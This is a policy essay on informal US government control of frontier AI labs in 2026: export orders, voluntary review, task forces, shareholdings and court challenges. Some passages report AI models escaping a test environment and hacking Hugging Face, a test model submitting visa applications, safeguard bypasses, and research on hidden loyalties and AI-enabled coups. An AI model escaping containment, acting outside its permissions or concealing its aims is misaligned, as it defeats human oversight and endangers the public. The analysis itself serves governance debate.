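A defender of the restriction can point to Anthropic's own assessment that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. When a trusted partner reported a way around those safeguards, officials could not determine in an afternoon how serious the bypass was. Waiting could have let hostile governments break into hospitals or power grids, whereas an unnecessary restriction would deprive customers of a product for a few weeks. The voluntary framework in the June 2 order gave officials no power to compel compliance, and Congress had passed nothing better. The restriction ended once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

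This is a good argument for a short pause on Fable 5 while experts tested the bypass. It is harder to apply to the actual order, which had no end date, gave the company no technical findings to answer and took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. Officials also did not restrict other models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could do the same thing. Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever", which made it harder to believe that the department was concerned only with software flaws. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a fair and open process.

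Whether the order was a last resort depends on what happened in the three days before the letter. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic says nobody told it why it should pause. Both accounts may be accurate if officials asked for a pause without explaining the danger. In that case, the order was not a last resort, because officials had not yet tried showing the company the evidence and giving it a deadline.

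## How the government gains control without a compulsory order

The government can get much of the control a licensing law would give it just by asking, as long as companies believe that refusing would hurt them more than agreeing. In June 2026 OpenAI held back the public launch of a new model because officials asked it to, though no statute or regulation required it. The government can also attach conditions to federal contracts, press companies to keep promises they made at the White House, and acquire shares in them. A company that gives in seldom has an order to challenge in court.

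### What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to set up voluntary pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it. The signed order allows up to 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

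The order provides for a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so a Pentagon official decides whether Anthropic's models are covered while the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court. The test measures only cyber capabilities, not other dangers such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

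The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which get it early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The public may wait longer. If a developer planned to serve partners on October 1 and the public on November 1, officials could have the model from September 1, two months before ordinary customers. Officials also help choose the partners. The order does not say what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it gives them no power to extend the review or block the release.

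Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the order's wording when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later. Even if it had, Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the order, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

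The order names no statute. It does not need one for what it formally does, because a president may tell his own officials to design a test and offer companies a voluntary arrangement. He would need a statute to punish a company that declined.

### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

Critics say the arrangement has become de facto licensing because, although it is called voluntary, companies do not in practice release a model without official consent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument, based on the order of events. On June 12 the export restriction on Anthropic's models showed what could happen to a company that fell out with the administration. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with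 the government, instead of launching it publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

This is good evidence that officials can delay a release without an order, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI agreed. Anthropic chose in April to limit its Mythos Preview model to partners, so a developer may have its own reasons for a staged release. Companies were also worried about the government before June. In May, sources at the leading labs said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The export order then showed how bad such a step could be. Few developers would want to be the first to test whether they need the government's consent by refusing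 a request and launching anyway.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It objects to one person having control without public rules. It imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats, or delaying one lab's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. It does not claim that either has happened. Without published criteria, an outsider could not easily tell such favoritism from a cautious technical judgment.

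The administration answers that it is cooperating with the industry instead of regulating it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made that case at a White House event on September 29. President Trump has praised the labs' "tremendous self-policing" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. His officials can also point to section 3(c) and to the lack of any penalty for staying out of the program.

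This description of the June 2 order is fair, but it leaves out the export restriction that followed ten days later. A 30-day review is short, companies had asked to work with the government on cyber defense, and officials can change a voluntary program faster than Congress can amend a law. But a program without penalties can still be hard to refuse if the same officials can impose penalties under another law.

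### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies in early August, but did not publish it. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, and the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the document. People expected the framework to resemble the tests the government was already running. A developer outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join the program without being able to read its terms.

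The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to allies such as Britain, which has its own institute for testing frontier models. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

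The framework's only known legal basis is Executive Order 14409. If the framework imposed duties on companies, the federal law on publishing rules (5 U.S.C. 552) would generally bar an agency from penalizing anyone for breaking a rule that it should have published but did not. The law makes an exception for people who had "actual and timely notice" of the rule's terms. That exception might cover the labs that attended the briefing, but it would not cover a smaller developer that nobody invited. Government lawyers would more likely avoid the question by saying that a voluntary framework contains no rules to publish.

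Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen, and the questions might help an attacker. But the government can publish the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the name of the official who makes the decision without revealing any test questions.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

The White House added a second voluntary program on September 29, the same day President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising internal controls on their models, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's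 board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

On October 4, Trump announced on social media the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic.

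The SI Force soon began telling companies what to do. After the State Department disclosed that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the group told developers to report and fix any rogue behavior immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build the reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has until about February 12, 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account, the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

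On December 3 the companies and the SI Force agreed that by December 31 each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A lab could therefore hire an auditor the day before the December 31 deadline, meet it, and have no audit findings for a year.

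No statute creates the SI Force. A president may convene his own officials without one, but doing so gives them no new power over companies. But these officials already have considerable powers. Clayton can exclude a supplier from the intelligence agencies' systems under the 2018 supply-chain law, if the interagency council recommends it. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it could argue that a broken public promise about safety was deceptive. Michael wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic. A lab that misses a voluntary deadline will disappoint officials who can use these other powers against it.

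The accord's commitments are modest, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. The accord gives the public no way to make a company keep its commitments, while officials can apply as much pressure as they like.

### The testing center and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal government's main civilian group for testing AI models. It has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, before it took its current name.

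In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a similar story from the news site The Information (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In that account, three senior officials from the center would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months before.

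The center was already weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the standards agency is now filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

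Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because officials closer to the president might get more attention and money. The center was never legally independent of the president, since it answers to a Commerce Secretary he can dismiss. But it could produce a technical finding that its political superiors disliked. In the June dispute, by Anthropic's account, the center thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards while the Commerce Secretary was keeping the model off the market. A court or a congressional committee would want to see such a finding. If the testers take direction from the office that decides what to do about a model, that decision may influence their tests.

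An informal reporting line makes this influence hard to trace. A formal transfer would produce a document showing who may instruct the staff and who may change a report. Developers also have an interest in such a document, because they give the center early access to valuable unreleased models and need to trust that its results will not depend on whether the government favors them.

### Contract terms

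The government can also use purchasing terms to influence a model. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets a president set purchasing policies that make federal buying more economical and efficient. Defense Secretary Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" was a contract term of this kind until he backed it with threats. In July 2025 the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the government contract only with developers whose large language models are "objective" and free of top-down ideological bias. An executive order against "woke AI" followed the same month.

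Such a term formally applies only to what the government buys. But training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to sell everyone the same one. If the developer changes how the model answers questions about race or climate to keep a federal contract, private users may get the changed answers too. The government would then have influenced what those users read without regulating private use.

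Courts have put some limits on this method. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts concluded that the Procurement Act probably did not allow President Biden to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A fourth court disagreed, but its ruling lost effect when the requirement ended. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use that money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. A developer could rely on that case if officials demanded changes to its public model. It would find it much harder to object to a requirement that applied only to a separate federal version.

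### Government shareholdings

Owning shares in a company can give the government more lasting influence, depending on what rights come with them. In August 2025, two weeks after President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, the government agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. It used existing funds. About $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip plants, and the rest came from a related program for secure military chips. The CHIPS Act allows the Commerce Secretary to give financial assistance and make agreements on terms he considers appropriate, but it does not mention buying shares. It is debatable whether the act permits him to do so, and Intel had no reason to object.

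The Intel shares give the government little formal power. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy more shares at a fixed price, but it can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business. In exchange, the government dropped its right to recover earlier grants or share in certain profits, conditions it could have enforced under a published program. Its influence through the deal now depends mostly on private conversations.

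The Pentagon made a different bargain with MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and is building plants to make magnets from them. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into ordinary shares, along with a warrant. Together these could give it a stake of about 15%. It used the subsidy power in Title III of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product for ten years, and committed to ensuring a buyer for all the magnets from a new plant. These guarantees probably give the Pentagon more influence than the stock, because the company's plans depend on them.

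The government has the most formal control over US Steel, through a "golden share" that it obtained as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. The share lets the government veto decisions such as closing certain plants, moving production abroad or relocating the headquarters. The government could set this condition because the president has the power to block foreign takeovers under Title VII of the same Act.

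The three arrangements would have very different effects at an AI lab.

| Terms | Formal rights at an AI lab | Likely influence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's | Almost none: the government votes with the board | Officials' calls get answered, and management gains a friendly shareholder |
| MP Materials' | Some rights as an investor, plus long-term purchase commitments | The lab plans its models around its largest customer |
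| US Steel's | A veto over listed decisions, which could include releasing weights or moving data centers abroad | Officials can stop a listed decision without declaring an emergency or proving a danger |

Existing statutes do not fit this kind of purchase well. CHIPS Act money is for semiconductors. Title III normally requires the president to find that industry could not provide the needed capability in time without government help. That would be hard to show for labs that raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors. The president can waive this finding in a declared emergency, but he would still need the money. The 2% stake that Axios priced at $60 billion would cost almost seven times as much as the Intel stake. A lab might instead give up shares in return for something it wants, such as an easier review of its next model, but exchanging shares for official permission would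 closely resemble a tax that Congress never passed.

A government that held shares in an AI company would be judging a company it partly owned. If it held 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion, each 1% rise in the lab's value would add $1 billion to the value of its stake, and delaying a rival's model could cause such a rise. Federal conflict-of-interest law restricts officials' personal holdings, not the government's own. Supporters of government shareholdings can reply that the public paid for much of the research behind AI and deserves part of the profits, and that a stake in a public company is visible in its accounts, whereas a telephone call from an official is not.

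Customers would gain no constitutional protection if the government took a minority stake in a lab. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes when the government created it by special law to pursue public aims and permanently appoints a majority of its directors. A lab that was 10% federally owned could therefore block a user's political speech at an official's suggestion, and the user would have to prove that the official caused the block.

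### Why this kind of control is hard to challenge

A company normally challenges a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and affects someone's legal rights or obligations. A request to delay a launch arguably does neither, because the company remains legally free to refuse. The Act also does not cover the president's own acts, since the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency".

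Acting informally does not fully protect the government in court, as Judge Lin's ruling on Hegseth's post showed. But that post was worded as an order, and an official who wants to avoid the same result will word the message as a request.

A claim of coercion under the First Amendment is more promising. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable. The commission could not ban books, and distributors were formally free to ignore it, but the Supreme Court judged the lists by their effect and held the system unconstitutional. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that a regulator may not threaten companies to make them punish someone else's speech. An AI developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model, or choosing how it answers, is protected expression,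 and the law on that question is unsettled.

It would also have to prove that the government's pressure caused its decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court dismissed the case because the users could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the past removals or would cause the ones they expected. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have faced the same difficulty. OpenAI could have testified about what officials said, but it had publicly described its decision as cooperation.

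Discrimination is even harder to prove without a published standard. A developer must show that officials treated a similar model better, which it cannot do without knowing the threshold, its rival's test results and the reasons for both decisions. Officials who acted properly might also be unable to prove it without revealing classified material.

Even a company with a good case may not want to sue. A lab needs the government's cooperation on contracts, exports and its next model, and the same officials would still decide all of those even if the lab won in court over one delayed launch. Anthropic sued over its exclusion from Pentagon contracts, but it negotiated when the government took its newest products off the market.

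## How to test a power for misuse by a president

Anyone drafting a power over AI companies should imagine it being used by the administration they trust least, and ask what that administration could do with it, who would find out about any abuse, who could stop it, and how fast. A power that officials could abuse for months before anyone noticed needs much tighter limits than one whose abuse a judge could end within a week.

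Drafters can run this test without judging the current president, because statutes outlast administrations. Harry Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, and in 2026 a defense secretary threatened to use it against an AI company. Each drafter might imagine an administration of the opposing party that is hostile to the company, such as a Democratic one that considers it a source of disinformation or a Republican one that considers it woke. Drafters should assume that officials will stay close to the wording of the law, since an act with a bad motive can look lawful.

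The June export letter does badly on this test. It let one cabinet secretary take a product off the world market in an evening. The public found out because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. Even so, Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* could not establish which officials had acted, how serious the bypass was, or how clearly the officials had explained it to the company. The Cato Institute (2026) thought this lack of transparency was incompatible with the rule of law when millions of people may lose access to a technology. No court had ruled on the order by the time it ended.

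### Punishing a critic

A president who wants to punish an AI company can exclude it from contracts, restrict its exports, or delay its next model, and can describe any of these as caution. The best evidence that this happens is the California ruling that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in retaliation, although the D.C. Circuit saw no retaliation in the parallel exclusion.

Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* treats the designation as part of a pattern in which the administration also targeted universities, news organizations and law firms that represented its opponents. A pattern makes a bad motive more likely in any one case but does not prove it. The article also argues that because the Constitution forbids Congress to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial, Congress cannot give the president a power to do the same thing. Unlike a free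 speech claim, this argument would protect a company that had said nothing controversial, but courts interpret "punish" narrowly. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected an attainder claim by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker that Congress had barred from federal systems, because the ban's purpose was to protect those systems.

Unequal treatment can be evidence of motive when officials don't reveal their reasons. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, points to the June order, which did not cover other developers' similar models. EFF does not claim to know whether the order was punishment or a misguided security measure. Outsiders usually won't know either, because a more careful administration can easily avoid the kind of insulting posts that helped Anthropic in California.

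Punishing one company also affects the others. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, free-market critics of AI regulation who dislike Anthropic's policy proposals, predicted that unexplained export orders would make companies delay new models. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them comparing the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab.

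### Favoring a rival or a donor

Officials can help a favored company by handling its case more quickly or leniently than its rivals' cases. Suppose a new model earns its maker $50 million a day. If officials review one company's model in 5 days and a rival's in 30, both reviews fit within the time limit in Executive Order 14409, but the favored company gains 25 days of sales, worth $1.25 billion.

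Favoritism is harder to detect than punishment because the company that benefits will not complain. There is also less evidence of it. The June order helped Anthropic's competitors, but no public evidence proves that officials meant it to. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. The same lack of limits lets officials overlook violations by a company they favor, and nobody would have grounds to sue over a penalty the government chose not to impose.

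### Removing limits on surveillance and weapons

In February, the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's contractual limits by demanding "any lawful use". That phrase permits more than most people would guess. For example, agencies can buy bulk data about Americans from brokers, including data they could not otherwise obtain, according to the Cato Institute. Cato wants Congress to close that loophole and reform section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes a program that targets foreigners abroad but also collects Americans' messages.

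Until recently, a shortage of staff limited what agencies could do with such data. A hundred analysts who each reviewed 20 people's records a day would need 500 working days to get through a million people, whereas a model running on enough chips might need one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labor could let a leader enforce neglected laws only against opponents, and all of this can be legal. Developers could train government AI systems to obey the law, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* concedes that such a system could still find and exploit loopholes, because doing so is legal.

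Few people would know about misuse of this kind, because secrecy rules bind those who could see it. Congress is best placed to set the limits, as Judge Lin implied when she said that her court could not decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress has set a limit for nuclear weapons, with language in the 2025 defense authorization act to preserve "meaningful human control" over launch decisions. The main rule on autonomy in other weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

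### Steering what models say

The clearest attempt to influence the content of AI models is Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful about facts and do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a vendor breaks these contract terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The complaint about bias had some basis, since the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures.

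The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice. Vendors must provide their usage policy, a summary of how the model works, user guides and a way for federal employees to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about content filters, bias tests, changes the company made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The budget office told agencies to make these requirements "material" to payment, which makes it easier to end a contract for default. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) adopted the rules for the department's own contracting in May 2026.

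So far these rules are fairly mild. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model, and agencies should avoid demanding weights where practicable. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) even criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

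A less restrained administration could do much more with the same contract terms. DEI is only an example of a dogma under those terms, so a later president could name climate denial or election denial instead without changing how the system works. Suppose a federal employee reports that a model described the president's tariffs as a tax on Americans. The vendor could defend the answer and risk the contract, or adjust the model. Many would adjust it without any official having to issue an order about tariffs.

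A power to approve new models before release would give officials more control over content than purchasing does, because a company refused approval would lose all its customers, not just the federal ones. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a reasonable condition, such as safeguards against writing cyberweapons, could turn into conditions on what models say as administrations change. This is a prediction, and there is no public evidence that the current testing program has been used this way. Companies could reply that a model's answers are protected speech. That claim is unsettled, though 1990s rulings on encryption exports give it some support.

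Outsiders are more likely to notice this kind of misuse than the other kinds. They can ask a model the same questions every month and publish any changes in its answers, but they would still have to show that the government caused those changes.

### Keeping the strongest models for the executive

A president could also keep the most capable models inside the executive branch by delaying their release or letting only approved institutions use them. In late June, the Commerce Department decided which hundred or so institutions regained access to Mythos 5. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a more drastic method, in which the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that private labs could no longer train frontier models. The government would not have to nationalize any labs, but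 whether the Act permits this is contested.

Congress, the courts and the press would then have to check an executive with better tools than theirs. Their disadvantage would be modest today, because several companies sell comparable models and open-weight models are not far behind. Forethought expects the gap to grow if AI begins to speed up its own development. A lead of a few months could then mean an enormous difference in ability, and companies already have such a lead over the public when they use new models internally.

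### Research on AI and seizures of power

A 2025 report by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers how extreme such advantages could become. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it appeared to serve the army but actually served another person. Forethought thinks a company's chief executive is the person most likely to do this. A few people could also keep for themselves AI that was better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

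These could lead to a military coup, or to a slower coup in which an elected leader uses his advantages to win elections, prosecute opponents and dismantle the limits on his power. Forethought's report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, so a coup using AI could become possible before an army is fully automated.

Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse, stall, leak or resign. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor. The refusals did not stop Nixon, but they caused a public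 outcry, and the House began an impeachment inquiry within weeks. An AI system trained to obey would have carried out the order in seconds, without a refusal or resignation to cause that outcry.

The dependence of rulers on other people is well established. Much of the rest of the argument is conjecture:

- AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power.
- Armies and governments will replace large numbers of people with it.
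- Their systems will put one person's orders above the law.
- Nobody will detect the problem in time to correct it.

Forethought said in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more advanced than existed then. Models have improved quickly since, but people still staff the armed forces and the civil service. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, which shows that hidden loyalty is possible in principle. Forethought described the deception achieved so far as basic and easy to discover.

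Forethought recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, that several companies supply it, and that contracts limit what officials can do with it. Yet under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, an administration could exclude a supplier because its model was built to refuse illegal orders. Forethought also admits that it is hard to specify what a system should do when, for example, the president and the courts disagree about what is legal.

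Hastings-Woodhouse examines what would happen if the government brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task) into one project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the training or internal use of a new model. One precedent is the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, and no more than three can be from one party. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have a plan for responding to an attempted coup from within.

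These safeguards mainly protect against accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power is beyond the paper's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not how the president meant to use it, so a president could use a safe model against political opponents and the board would have no say. Forethought advises against a single project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers, because no outside developer would be advanced enough to check its work.

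### A halt order before an election

Larkspur, an invented company, has a model that 60 million Americans use, and its chief executive has endorsed the president's opponent. On a Friday, 25 days before the election, government testers report a way around the model's safeguards. The flaw is real but minor, and two rival models share it. The Commerce Secretary sends Larkspur an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

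| Day | What happens | Does a check work? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary signs the letter over the objections of career lawyers | No. He does not need their agreement, and nobody outside the department knows of their objections |
| 0 | Larkspur cannot tell foreigners from Americans, so it shuts the model off for everyone | No. Export law protects American users on paper only |
| 1 | Larkspur publishes the letter | Yes. The public knows about the order, though not the classified evidence behind it |
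| 3 | Larkspur sues, claiming retaliation | Partly. A judge can hear the constitutional claim but cannot apply the ordinary test of whether the decision was reasonable |
| 5 | Members of Congress demand an explanation | No. The Secretary has no deadline to answer, and Congress is away campaigning |
| 20 | The judge blocks the order | Yes, but voters have been without the model for nearly three weeks |
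| 21 | An appeals court suspends the ruling while it considers the case | No. The model stays off |
| 25 | The election takes place | Partly. Voters can punish the president's party, but cannot know whether the danger was real |
| 26 | The Secretary withdraws the letter | No. The court may now dismiss the case |

The judge's timing is based on the Anthropic litigation. The California court issued its preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, Larkspur would get a ruling five days before the election. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to deny Anthropic temporary relief, which would put Larkspur's ruling eight days after the election.

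Courts can move faster. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first went to court. But the government needed a judge's order to stop publication and had to justify it. The Commerce Secretary can act without a judge's order, so Larkspur is worse off each day the court takes to rule.

The judge may also rule for the government. Larkspur has to show that the endorsement was a substantial motive for the letter, and the Secretary can point to a real flaw. Larkspur's best evidence is that the Secretary took no action against the two rival models. If he had also written an angry post about the endorsement, the company would have a much better case.

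Larkspur would be unlikely to win compensation. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over retaliation against their speech.

The order would probably not decide the election, because voters could switch to another model in minutes and the states would still run the voting. The greater harm might come later, when every other AI company remembered what had happened to the one whose chief executive endorsed a candidate, whether that candidate won or lost.

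### The case for trusting a president with power

Courts and elections restrain presidents. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs, and Judge Lin struck down the ban on Anthropic. The law firms and universities that sued the administration on First Amendment grounds had all won in federal court by March, according to Just Security. Presidents also leave office, and officials who expect the other party to inherit a power have some reason to use it carefully. These restraints work better against measures that last for months or years, like the tariffs, than against an order that achieves its purpose in three weeks.

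Companies can abuse power too, so drafters should also imagine the company run by the executive they trust least. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, calls the ban a power grab but adds that letting technology companies dominate the rules for AI would also be undemocratic. Raul served in the Reagan administration and signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive automates his company, builds a private army of drones and overthrows the government that tries to break the company up. That is a long way off, if it ever happens, but a chief executive could already cut off a hospital or an army that had no other supplier, and voters cannot remove him.

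Another objection is that a president determined to break the law will ignore any limits Congress writes. Forethought answers that many would-be abusers are opportunists who act only if they have an easy chance. Other powerful people can also defend a limit if removing it would hurt them. Limits written in advance are therefore more useful against an opportunistic president than against one planning a coup.

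The strongest objection is that refusing to grant a power does not stop officials from acting, as the June order showed. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) suggests that such improvisation may be worse than an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency of the kind libertarians usually oppose. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that the company asked for what it got, because Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models shortly before that order. But Amodei wanted the power to cover four specific risks, depend partly on outside assessments, and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order had none of those limits.

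So drafters should also ask what the administration they trust least would do if Congress passed nothing. In Larkspur's case, the Secretary shut the model down without any new law. A statute requiring him to show a judge his evidence within days would have given him clearer power to halt a dangerous model and made it harder for him to halt Larkspur's for the wrong reason.

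## Choosing what new authority to grant

Congress could grant officials powers ranging from a right to be told about dangerous models to ownership of the companies that build them. The events of 2026 support powers between these extremes: mandatory incident reports, tests by people the developer does not pay, and authority to halt a dangerous model for a few days until a judge decides whether to extend the halt. Requiring a license before every release is harder to justify, mainly because officials could hurt a company by not acting on its application.

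### The case for new authority

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them not yet released, escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills and had prompted them to attempt complex attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued afterwards that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes their control.

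The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a model during a test. It is weaker evidence for giving the government power to halt models, because OpenAI had strong reasons to stop the attack itself once it knew. Rules on containing models under test would have addressed the cause more directly. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such rules to a pending bill.

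On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts of unreleased models, but the employees, unlike members of Congress, have seen the models. If the employees are right, a law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover the most dangerous ones.

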